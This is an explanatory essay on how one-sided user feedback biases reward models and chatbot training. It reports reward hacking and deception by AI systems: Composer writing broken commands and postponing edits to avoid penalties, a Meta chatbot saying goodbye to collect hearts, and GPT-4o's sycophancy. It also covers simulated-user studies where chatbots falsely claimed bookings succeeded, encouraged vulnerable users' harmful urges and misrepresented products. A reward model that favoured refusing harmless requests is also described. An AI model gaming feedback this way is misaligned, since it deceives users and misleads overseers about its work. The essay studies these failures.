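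The drug was the same throughout. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. On that account, more people really did feel unwell. But the coverage may also have prompted people to report symptoms they would not otherwise have reported. The paper cites estimates that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach national databases. If the share was 5% before the coverage, reports could have increased thirteenfold without any additional reactions. Knowing roughly how many patients took the drug doesn't help to distinguish these explanations. In the antidepressant trials, by contrast, the FDA had a verdict on every trial as well as the total number.

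Not all publicity has such an effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, looked at 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued a safety alert. For 43 of them, the researchers could also pick a "sham alert", a date five quarters before the real one when there had been no alert. Reports rose by at least half in the two quarters after 7 of the 43 real alerts and after 7 of the 43 sham ones. A few drugs showed a clear jump after an alert, but most didn't. The sham dates always fell earlier in a drug's life, when its reports may still have been growing, so the comparison could hide a modest effect. An FDA alert also draws much less attention than a series of stories on the evening news.

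The time since a drug's launch may also affect how many side effects people report. The abstract of *Adverse event reporting patterns of newly approved drugs in the USA* (2013) describes the traditional rule, called the Weber effect, that reports increase for two years after launch and then decline. Newer data often don't fit this pattern. According to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*, a study of 62 drugs launched between 2006 and 2010 found that reports grew for three quarters and then held roughly steady for the next 13. In *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy in the European Union, only one drug followed the Weber pattern. Analysts therefore can't use one standard curve to correct for a drug's age.

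### Learning from biased ratings

Biased ratings can still be useful to someone who knows how biased they are. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) argue in *Learning from Online Ratings* that eBay buyers can quickly learn whether a seller is good, even though bad experiences rarely lead to a rating.

Their model has two kinds of seller. American online shoppers in a survey of 1,000 estimated on average that a purchase goes well 88% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49% of the time with a low-quality one. The researchers then chose reporting rates that made the model match eBay's records. In the model, a buyer leaves a rating with a probability of at least 0.74 after a good experience and at least 0.07 after a bad one. Both probabilities increase with how much the purchase changed the buyer's opinion of the seller. Each new buyer uses the seller's whole record, including unrated sales, to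 work out how likely the seller is to be high-quality.

In simulations of 10,000 sellers, the record identified the seller's type correctly 95% of the time after 25 transactions, about 17 of which had ratings. Calling every seller high-quality would have been right 69% of the time. Learning was fast even though buyers reported bad experiences less often than good ones. Raising the reporting rate for bad experiences to match the rate for good ones made it faster, almost as fast as if buyers rated every sale.

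The formula for the observed share helps explain why this works. With reporting rates of 0.74 and 0.07, a high-quality seller gets about 99% positive ratings and a low-quality seller about 91%. A naive buyer would think both were excellent. A buyer who knows the reporting rates can tell that 91% is a bad sign, because the rates are the same for both kinds of seller, so the better seller always has a higher share of positive ratings.

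A missing rating is also informative. By the model's formulas, an unrated first sale lowers the chance that a seller is high-quality from 69% to about 56%.

The argument assumes that buyers see which transactions went unrated, that they know how reporting depends on experience, and that each seller's quality is fixed. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that the model would be much harder to solve if buyers saw only a seller's score and percentage of positive ratings. They think buyers are aware of the bias, because the shoppers in the survey expected even high-quality sellers to disappoint them more often than eBay's ratings imply. But a shopper can suspect that ratings are too generous without knowing the reporting rates well enough to correct for the bias.

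How quickly buyers learn also depends on the details of the model. In the 2022 version of the paper, Hui and colleagues concluded that buyers needed about 100 transactions to have a very good idea of a seller's type. In the later version, buyers essentially know the type after 50.

A chatbot developer can see which answers went unrated, but learns almost nothing from them when only 1.4% of users report. The developer can still get enough ratings, because collecting 17 at that rate would take about 1,200 answers, which a popular chatbot produces very quickly. But the developer doesn't know a/b, which the buyers in the model do know.

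## What a reward model learns from one-sided labels

In the running example, 90 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers drew approval, 50 drew objections and 9,860 drew no feedback. A reward model like Meta's is a classifier, so every answer it trains on needs a label of 1 or 0. The developer can drop the answers without feedback, count them as objections (as Meta did) or count them as approvals.

Training penalises a classifier more when it gives the actual label a lower probability. If 30% of similar answers are labelled 1, the average penalty on them is lowest when the classifier predicts 30%. With enough data, the classifier's score for an answer is therefore the share of similar answers labelled 1. The meaning of that share depends on how the developer labelled answers that received no feedback.

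### Three ways to label silence

If the developer drops the silent cases, the classifier learns the observed share of approvals, whose odds are the true odds times a/b. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the score = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(a/b)

The reporting bias is now a single number added to the score. When a is 1% and b is 5%, that number is log(1/5), or about −1.6.

If the developer counts silence as objection, only reported approvals get the label 1, so the classifier learns qa. This doesn't depend on the objection-reporting rate b, because a dissatisfied user's answer gets a 0 whether or not the user complains. If the developer counts silence as approval, only reported objections get the label 0, so the classifier learns 1 − (1 − q)b, which doesn't depend on a.

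This table shows the scores for two kinds of answer, one that satisfies 90% of users and one that satisfies 80%, with a at 1% and b at 5% for both:

| Silent cases | What the classifier learns | Score if q is 90% | Score if q is 80% | The ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Log-odds of q, plus log(a/b) | 64% | 44% | a/b is the same for every answer |
| Counted as objections | qa | 0.9% | 0.8% | a is the same for every answer |
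| Counted as approvals | 1 − (1 − q)b | 99.5% | 99% | b is the same for every answer |

Each of the three formulas increases with q, so if a and b are the same for every output, all three methods rank the better answer first and only the level is wrong. The ranking is often enough for training. Meta's procedure, for instance, picks the best of four answers to the same prompt.

The methods need very different amounts of data. To tell the two kinds of answer apart with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 65,000 of each when counting silence as objection, about 3,000 when dropping silence, and about 2,300 when counting it as approval. Counting silence as objection takes the most data because it gives both the same label, which discards the information in the objections.

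### Where the ranking breaks down

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to fix the heating. One answer is a ready-made letter. It satisfies 60% of the people who see it, and half of those copy it. Another answer explains which local office can order the repair. It satisfies 90%, but most people read it and leave, and only 5% of the satisfied ones copy anything.

If the developer counts copying as approval and everything else as objection, the letter scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the advice scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The reward model gives the worse answer a much higher score, and a policy trained on these scores will write more letters.

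The order reverses because satisfied readers are ten times as likely to copy the letter as the advice, while the advice satisfies only one and a half times as many people. When two answers are closer in quality, a much smaller difference in reporting can reverse their order. If they satisfy 82% and 80% of users, the worse one ranks higher if its satisfied users are more than 2.5% likelier to report approval, say at a rate of 1.03% instead of 1%.

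Errors on close pairs seem to be the most damaging kind. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 30% of them nearly destroyed the reward signal when Wu chose the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when Wu chose the clearest ones. The damage was also hard to see in the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed at random. Reversed comparisons differ from missing reports, so these figures don't carry over directly. But a developer who tests a reward model on the same kind of clicks it was trained on is even less likely to notice a problem, because the test labels contain the same bias.

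Reporting also varies by topic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, observe that users may copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation, whether or not they liked it. This matters less when the reward model only has to compare answers to the same prompt, since they share a topic. Reporting that varies with style or format is a bigger problem, because answers to the same prompt can differ in these ways.

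Dropping the silent cases partly protects against differences in how often groups give feedback. If programmers use both thumbs buttons ten times as often as other people, a and b both rise tenfold and a/b doesn't change. Counting silence as objection would make answers about programming look ten times better.

The ranking can be wrong even if each user is equally likely to report satisfaction with any answer that satisfies them. For example, half of a chatbot's users might like jokes and leave a heart on 1% of the answers that satisfy them, while the other half leave one on 0.1%. A jokey answer satisfies 90% of the first half and 30% of the second, or 60% overall. A plain answer satisfies 60% of the first half and 90% of the second, or 75% overall. Per 10,000 views, the jokey answer gets an average of 46.5 hearts and the plain one 34.5. A reward model trained on these hearts without knowing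 who is asking will score the jokey answer higher, because the users who like jokes leave hearts more often.

### When a wrong level does harm

Even if the ranking is right, a developer can't treat the scores as approval rates. Suppose a company blocks any answer with a score below 50%, again with a at 1% and b at 5%. If it counted silence as objection in training, it will block everything, because even an answer that satisfies everyone scores only 1%. If it counted silence as approval, it will block nothing, because even an answer that satisfies no one scores 95%. If it dropped the silent cases, it will block any answer that satisfies fewer than 83% of users.

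Adding several rewards together causes a similar problem. Suppose one answer satisfies 90% of users and scores 0.60 on a separate accuracy test, while another satisfies 80% and scores 0.61. With the true approval rates, the totals are 1.50 and 1.41, so the first answer ranks higher. If the reward model has learned qa, with q = 0.01, the totals are 0.609 and 0.618, and the second ranks higher. The 10-point gap in satisfaction has shrunk to 0.1 points, so the 1-point gap in accuracy now determines the ranking.

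A constant shift such as log(a/b) is harmless in a sum, since it adds the same amount to every answer's total. If the feedback scores shrink uniformly, the developer can correct for it by giving them a larger weight. But if a varies by topic, a single weight will be too large for topics where people often react and too small for others.

### Unwatched programmes as weak dislikes

Developers of recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a system that recommended television programmes based on what people had watched. A viewer who has never watched a programme may dislike it, never have heard of it or have been out when it was on. Hu and colleagues couldn't drop the unwatched programmes, because that would have left only positive examples.

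They solved this by recording a preference of 1 for every programme a person had watched and 0 for every other, and giving each preference a confidence of 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the person had watched the programme. An unwatched programme counts as a dislike with a weight of 1, a programme watched once as a like with a weight of 41, and one watched twice as a like with a weight of 81. The system then fits a short list of numbers to each viewer and each programme, so that multiplying a viewer's list by a programme's list reproduces the preference as closely as possible, with errors counting in proportion to their weight.

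The weights change the level of the scores but add no information about why someone didn't watch. If 1% of similar viewers have watched a programme once, the best-fitting score for that group is 41 × 0.01 / (41 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 29%. If 2% have watched it, the score is 46%. The weighting multiplies the odds by 41 for every programme, so the more-watched programme always ranks higher. A good programme that few people know about still scores below a mediocre one that everyone has heard of, unless the viewing habits of similar people raise its score.

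Also in 2008, Rong Pan and colleagues proposed related schemes that gave unclicked items a low weight or trained on only a sample of them. The inflated level doesn't matter for recommendations, since the system shows each viewer the programmes with the highest scores. Meta's decision to raise the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% works in much the same way, multiplying the odds by about 111.

Hu and colleagues considered it reasonable to drop unrated items when people give star ratings, because users then report both likes and dislikes, which gives a balanced picture. The eBay estimates show that letting people give both kinds of rating doesn't guarantee that balance.

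### Training on replies and hearts

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) counted silence as objection in conversations with an earlier Meta chatbot, BlenderBot. It used 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages from August 2022 to January 2023 and derived several sets of labels from what users did next. In the simplest, a message was good if the user replied and bad if the user left. Others required a reply of at least 20 words, or a joyful reply of at least five, for a good label.

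For each set, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies at each turn and used the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the results with the original chatbot's replies, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour:

| What counted as approval | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
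|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no such training | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more provocative, but people didn't like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may goad users into responding. Because the labels treated any reply as approval and silence as objection, they mislabeled users who stayed to argue and users who enjoyed the chat but went to bed.

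Meta avoided that mistake in its later work on hearts, which Han and colleagues describe. The team first checked whether hearts were related to users coming back. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations between users, so they don't show that an answer with more hearts is better than another answer to the same question.

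The reward model tracked differences in hearts between versions of the chatbot well, but it greatly overestimated the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score the answers of ten earlier versions, none of them trained directly for hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in A/B tests. However, the average score for the version without training on hearts was 2.2%, about 22 times the actual rate. An overestimate is expected because they had raised the share of hearts in the training data.

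The correlation shows that the model can rank versions by hearts, which is qa, and not necessarily by q. The training runs show the difference. Each version in the A/B test answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
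| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that training.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People probably don't like goodbyes twice as much as other messages. Han and colleagues note that users tend to leave a heart to close a conversation, so the approval-reporting rate, a, is higher for farewells. The policy could therefore collect more hearts by raising a without raising q. Because of when people happen to react, BlenderBot's classifier rewarded keeping people in the conversation, while Meta's rewarded ending it.

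This may not explain all of the 28% increase. The chatbot's tone also became warmer, and the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may really have preferred a warmer tone. But the 16% fall in the helpfulness score suggests that the answers got worse in other ways, and Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

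The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because people rarely leave hearts on those. In this case the reports may be accurate, since someone who wanted dangerous instructions is dissatisfied with a correct refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. For the goodbyes, Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights. They suggest that future work could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

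### Training only on clear reactions

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) dropped the silent cases instead. Peng and colleagues had an AI model classify what users typed after an answer in the WildChat logs. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues had found feedback in at least 80% of follow-up messages from the same collection. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Peng and colleagues told their model to call a message neutral unless it contained strong evidence otherwise, while Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request as an objection.

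The researchers labelled the full dataset on five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and added a category for users who build on an answer with evident interest. They relabelled about 12,300 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a nearby answer on a similar subject, and this enlarged the positive group by 29%. They then discarded the remaining neutral cases, leaving 186,000 examples.

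By those numbers, about three in ten of the final labels were positive, compared with one in eighteen of the clear reactions in the first sample. The share rose because the researchers changed what counted as a report of approval, which changed a/b, and not because users were happier. Their instructions also let the labelling model settle unclear cases by judging the answer itself, so some labels may reflect the model's judgment rather than anything the user wrote.

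WildReward, the resulting reward model, predicts the probability that a user's reaction lies above each boundary between the four remaining levels, and adds these probabilities to get a score. The version with 8 billion parameters got 69.7% correct on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore superficial style. The best of eight existing reward models got 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0%, while the best model scored 95.1%.

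WildReward was also better than conventional reward models at separating answers users liked from ones they disliked across different prompts, which a developer needs to apply a single threshold. But the test labels came from a procedure similar to the one that produced its training labels, which gives it an advantage. Its scores improved when it was trained on the same amount of data from ten times as many users, which makes sense if a small group of frequent reporters has unusual tastes.

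Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy to prefer the better answer in each pair. The policy's average result on six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when a reward model trained on human comparisons chose the pairs. Clear reactions can therefore train a useful reward model even when most of the messages are discarded.

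The greatest weakness was again in refusals. Users had objected to many refusals of dangerous requests, and the researchers corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the data. The effect on a 4-billion-parameter version was enormous:

| Test | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

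A likely reason is that people rarely thank a chatbot for refusing, so nearly all the reports on refusals were objections, and no other labels counteracted the few hundred corrected ones. Peng and colleagues present the correction as an improvement, but it also made the reward model much more likely to favour refusing a harmless request.

### Unpaired labels and class weights

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Users in ordinary chats almost never provide this, because each sees one answer and either clicks thumbs up or down or doesn't react. Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of pairs matters, using a public dataset of paired comparisons. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled it 1 or 0, and trained a reward model on these labelled answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than a model trained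 on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. The experiment shows that reward models can work without pairs, but it doesn't test the effect of missing ratings, because every answer they kept had a label.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a policy directly on such labels, without a separate reward model. Its full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO starts by measuring how much more likely the policy has become to write a given answer than it was before training:

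r = log(probability under the current policy / probability under the original policy)

It then compares r with a reference point, z, which estimates how far the policy has moved from the original on average. The training loss is smallest when r is well above z for approved answers and well below z for answers with objections. If the policy becomes more likely to write everything that resembles an approved answer, z rises too and the loss doesn't fall. To reduce the loss, the policy has to learn what distinguishes approved answers from the rest.

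The developer can set a weight for each class, λ<sub>D</sub> for approvals (the "desirable" examples) and λ<sub>U</sub> for objections. Apart from these weights, at any given r an approval raises an answer's probability as strongly as an objection lowers it. So if several users have reported on the same kind of answer, its probability goes up when

λ<sub>D</sub> × qa > λ<sub>U</sub> × (1 − q)b

Unequal reporting rates change the share of users an answer must satisfy before training makes the policy more likely to write it. If approvals and objections have equal weight, and 1% of satisfied users report approval while 5% of dissatisfied users report an objection, the answer must satisfy more than 83% of users. An answer that satisfies 80% draws more objections than approvals, so the policy learns to avoid it.

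Class weights can fix this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the weighted number of approvals is between 1 and 1.5 times the weighted number of objections. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a range of 1 to 1.33. In the running example, with 90 approvals and 50 objections, a ratio of 1 requires a weight of 50/90 on approvals if objections have a weight of 1. This weight moves the threshold in the inequality to 90%, which is the chatbot's average approval rate. The reporting rates cancel out, and the policy becomes more likely to write above-average answers and less likely to write below-average ones.

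Ethayarajh and colleagues tested an extreme imbalance by randomly discarding 90% of the approved answers from a dataset and raising the weight on the remaining approved answers to 13.33. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on this reduced dataset still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. Every approved answer had the same chance of staying in the data, so the test shows that weights can make up for a low approval-reporting rate that is the same for all answers.

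Weighting approvals can't correct for a difference in reporting rates that varies with the kind of answer. Suppose satisfied users are twice as likely to report when an answer ends with a goodbye. The threshold for such answers, meaning the share of users they must satisfy to become more common, then falls from 90% to about 82%. An answer with a goodbye that satisfies 85% of users becomes more common, while any other answer that satisfies 85% becomes rarer. Changing the weight can't fix this because it applies to all approvals and moves both thresholds together.

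KTO partly resists bad labels, because an example has little influence once its r is very far from z. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps the method ignore mislabelled answers, at the risk of also ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn. But a heart on a goodbye is an accurate label. The user did like the message, and the bias comes from all the equally good messages that nobody marked. When people disagree about an answer, KTO with equal weights follows the majority of those who reported. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that such feedback may come from an unrepresentative part of the population. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues got such mixed results when they applied KTO to real chat logs.

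Weighting the classes can't help when one is empty, as happens when a developer ignores users who don't respond and collects only hearts or only complaints. Hugging Face notes that the data should in theory contain at least one example of each class, but that some users have successfully trained on only approvals or only objections. For objections alone, it recommends a conservative learning rate, so that each step changes the policy only slightly.

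## How a model trained on complaints learns to avoid them

Suppose a developer trains a policy on objections alone. An answer that draws an objection earns −1 and any other answer earns 0, so the average reward is:

−(1 − q)b

The reward can't go above 0, and a policy can bring it closer to 0 in two ways. It can satisfy more users, which raises q, or it can make dissatisfied users less likely to object, which lowers b.

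In the running example, q is 90% and b is 5%, so 50 of every 10,000 answers draw an objection. Raising q to 95% or lowering b to 2.5% would halve that number. The reward can rise while the answers get worse. If q falls to 80% and b falls to 2%, twice as many users are dissatisfied but only 40 object.

When dissatisfied users stay silent, the model has less incentive to satisfy them. If only 5% of dissatisfied users object, raising the share of satisfying answers by one percentage point prevents 5 objections per 10,000 answers. If all of them objected, the same improvement would prevent 100.

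A policy can draw fewer objections without doing better work in at least four ways:

- It can do less. A coding model that writes no code gives the user nothing to reject.
- It can leave the scored channel, by producing outputs that the developer throws away before training.
- It can hide faults, so that the user sees nothing to object to.
- It can please the user, for example with flattery.

Hiding a fault raises q rather than lowering b, because a user who never finds the fault counts as satisfied. Flattery can lower b by stopping a disappointed user from objecting, or raise q by making the user like a bad answer. Asking every user for a verdict would expose a policy that had only lowered b, but not one that had made users like bad answers.

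### Cursor Tab: when to suggest nothing

Doing less is sometimes right. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average:

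0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. If Cursor had penalised rejections without rewarding acceptances, no suggestion could earn a reward above 0, and the safest policy would be to suggest nothing.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and programmers used both models equally, they accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so the new model had mostly cut suggestions they would have rejected.

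### Composer's broken commands and postponed edits

Cursor later also trained Composer, which handles larger coding tasks, on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues (2026) describe two ways Composer avoided bad rewards.

Composer reads files and runs programs by writing commands in a required format. The team at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so invalid commands never led to a negative reward, and Composer began to write them on tasks it was likely to fail.

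Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and a broken command earns 0. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, so the model does better by issuing a broken command. Cursor fixed this by including broken commands in the training data as negative examples. If each one earns −1, even an attempt with a low chance of success earns more on average.

Training can produce the broken commands without any planning by the model, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so other outputs, including broken commands, become more likely.

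Composer also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward function never made asking more questions worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't intervened. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Their account doesn't include the new formula.

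A reward that counts approvals can have the opposite effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, says that users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but do react to the concrete answer that follows. The question gets no credit, even if it made the good answer possible, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. This may also be why the chatbots that Han and colleagues trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions.

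Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Better work would produce these changes, but so would some kinds of avoidance. If a model attempted only safe edits, more of them would probably survive and users would probably complain less. The results don't include the editing rate or the share of tasks completed, either of which would help separate the two explanations. Shorter waits may also have put users in a better mood. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of these small changes is noise.

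### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a chatbot that pleased its users too much. The new reward signal used both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model could earn reward by attracting approval as well as by avoiding objections. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information.

According to OpenAI, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

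*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail about the testers. OpenAI tried several versions on users and found that they preferred the answers of one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

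OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company is sure about what it added, what its tests missed and whose doubts it overruled, but less sure about what made the model sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have done so in combination. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

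OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. None of these accounts describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, which would most directly test that explanation.

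The new signal can't explain all of the flattery. The version that OpenAI restored dated from March, before the company added the signal, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Thumbs ratings could still have contributed to the March version, because OpenAI says it uses them more generally to shape its models' behaviour.

One-sided reporting probably explains only part of the case. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right that HH's users came back more often, a difference in who clicks the thumbs buttons can't explain it, because coming back isn't a rating. Many of the users in the A/B test seem to have liked HH, and it might have won even if all of them had rated every answer. The larger problem was probably that people enjoyed the flattery at the time, so their ratings were poor evidence of whether it was good for them.

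Reporting habits may have worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy. *CharacterFlywheel* found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and it connects this habit with the sycophancy. A policy could then gain approvals by sounding like the end of a pleasant conversation, much as Meta's earlier chatbot gained hearts by saying goodbye. But OpenAI hasn't published how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate flattering and plain answers, so outsiders can't calculate how much reporting habits contributed.

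After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Meta's team instead limited how it uses the ratings. Its models that predict thumbs-up only help choose among candidate answers for training examples, and don't provide a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The policy then learns from the best of a limited set of answers, so training is less able to push it towards whatever raises the predicted rating.

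### Training against simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on thumbs ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they had the new version talk to more simulated users and trained it on the new ratings.

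In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it discouraged the user from making the trip, or carried on as if it hadn't tried to book anything.

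In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The chatbot learned to identify these users from descriptions of their personalities and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

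The researchers also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Treating the removed conversations as negative examples, as Cursor later did with broken commands, helped in some settings, but no single filter worked best overall.

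Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to get good ratings, and they call one of these settings unrealistic. Their experiments show that training can teach a model harmful behaviour when that behaviour gets good ratings, but they don't show how often real users rate such behaviour well.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a later test that separates the timing of feedback from the problem of silence. They trained shopping assistants to help simulated customers choose among three products. Each assistant could see all the features, but the customers had to rely on what it told them. They scored each outcome at −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price.

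When the simulated customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but the average score for their purchases fell below zero. One assistant falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the customers instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose. Customers in both versions always gave a verdict, so silence can't explain the failure. Those who gave immediate feedback didn't yet know what was wrong with the product.

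Evidence from real people is more disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check a model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long stories. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although it was barely more accurate. They also accepted more of its wrong answers.

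*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, traces much of this result to faults in the experiment. The training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check the answer.

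When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy fell to around chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original setup. They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the tests with people. Still, the improvement with full stories suggests that training is more likely to produce better work when the model can realistically get the answer right. Composer's broken commands fit this idea, since they appeared on tasks it was likely to fail.

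### Can real users expose avoidance?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to exploit the reward, but argue that the exploits are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when the model hasn't done what they needed. Cursor can then treat each exploit as a bug report. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, similarly argues that real feedback reduces the risk of exploiting a reward model's errors. In its A/B tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model, though longer watch time doesn't show that people were glad to have watched.

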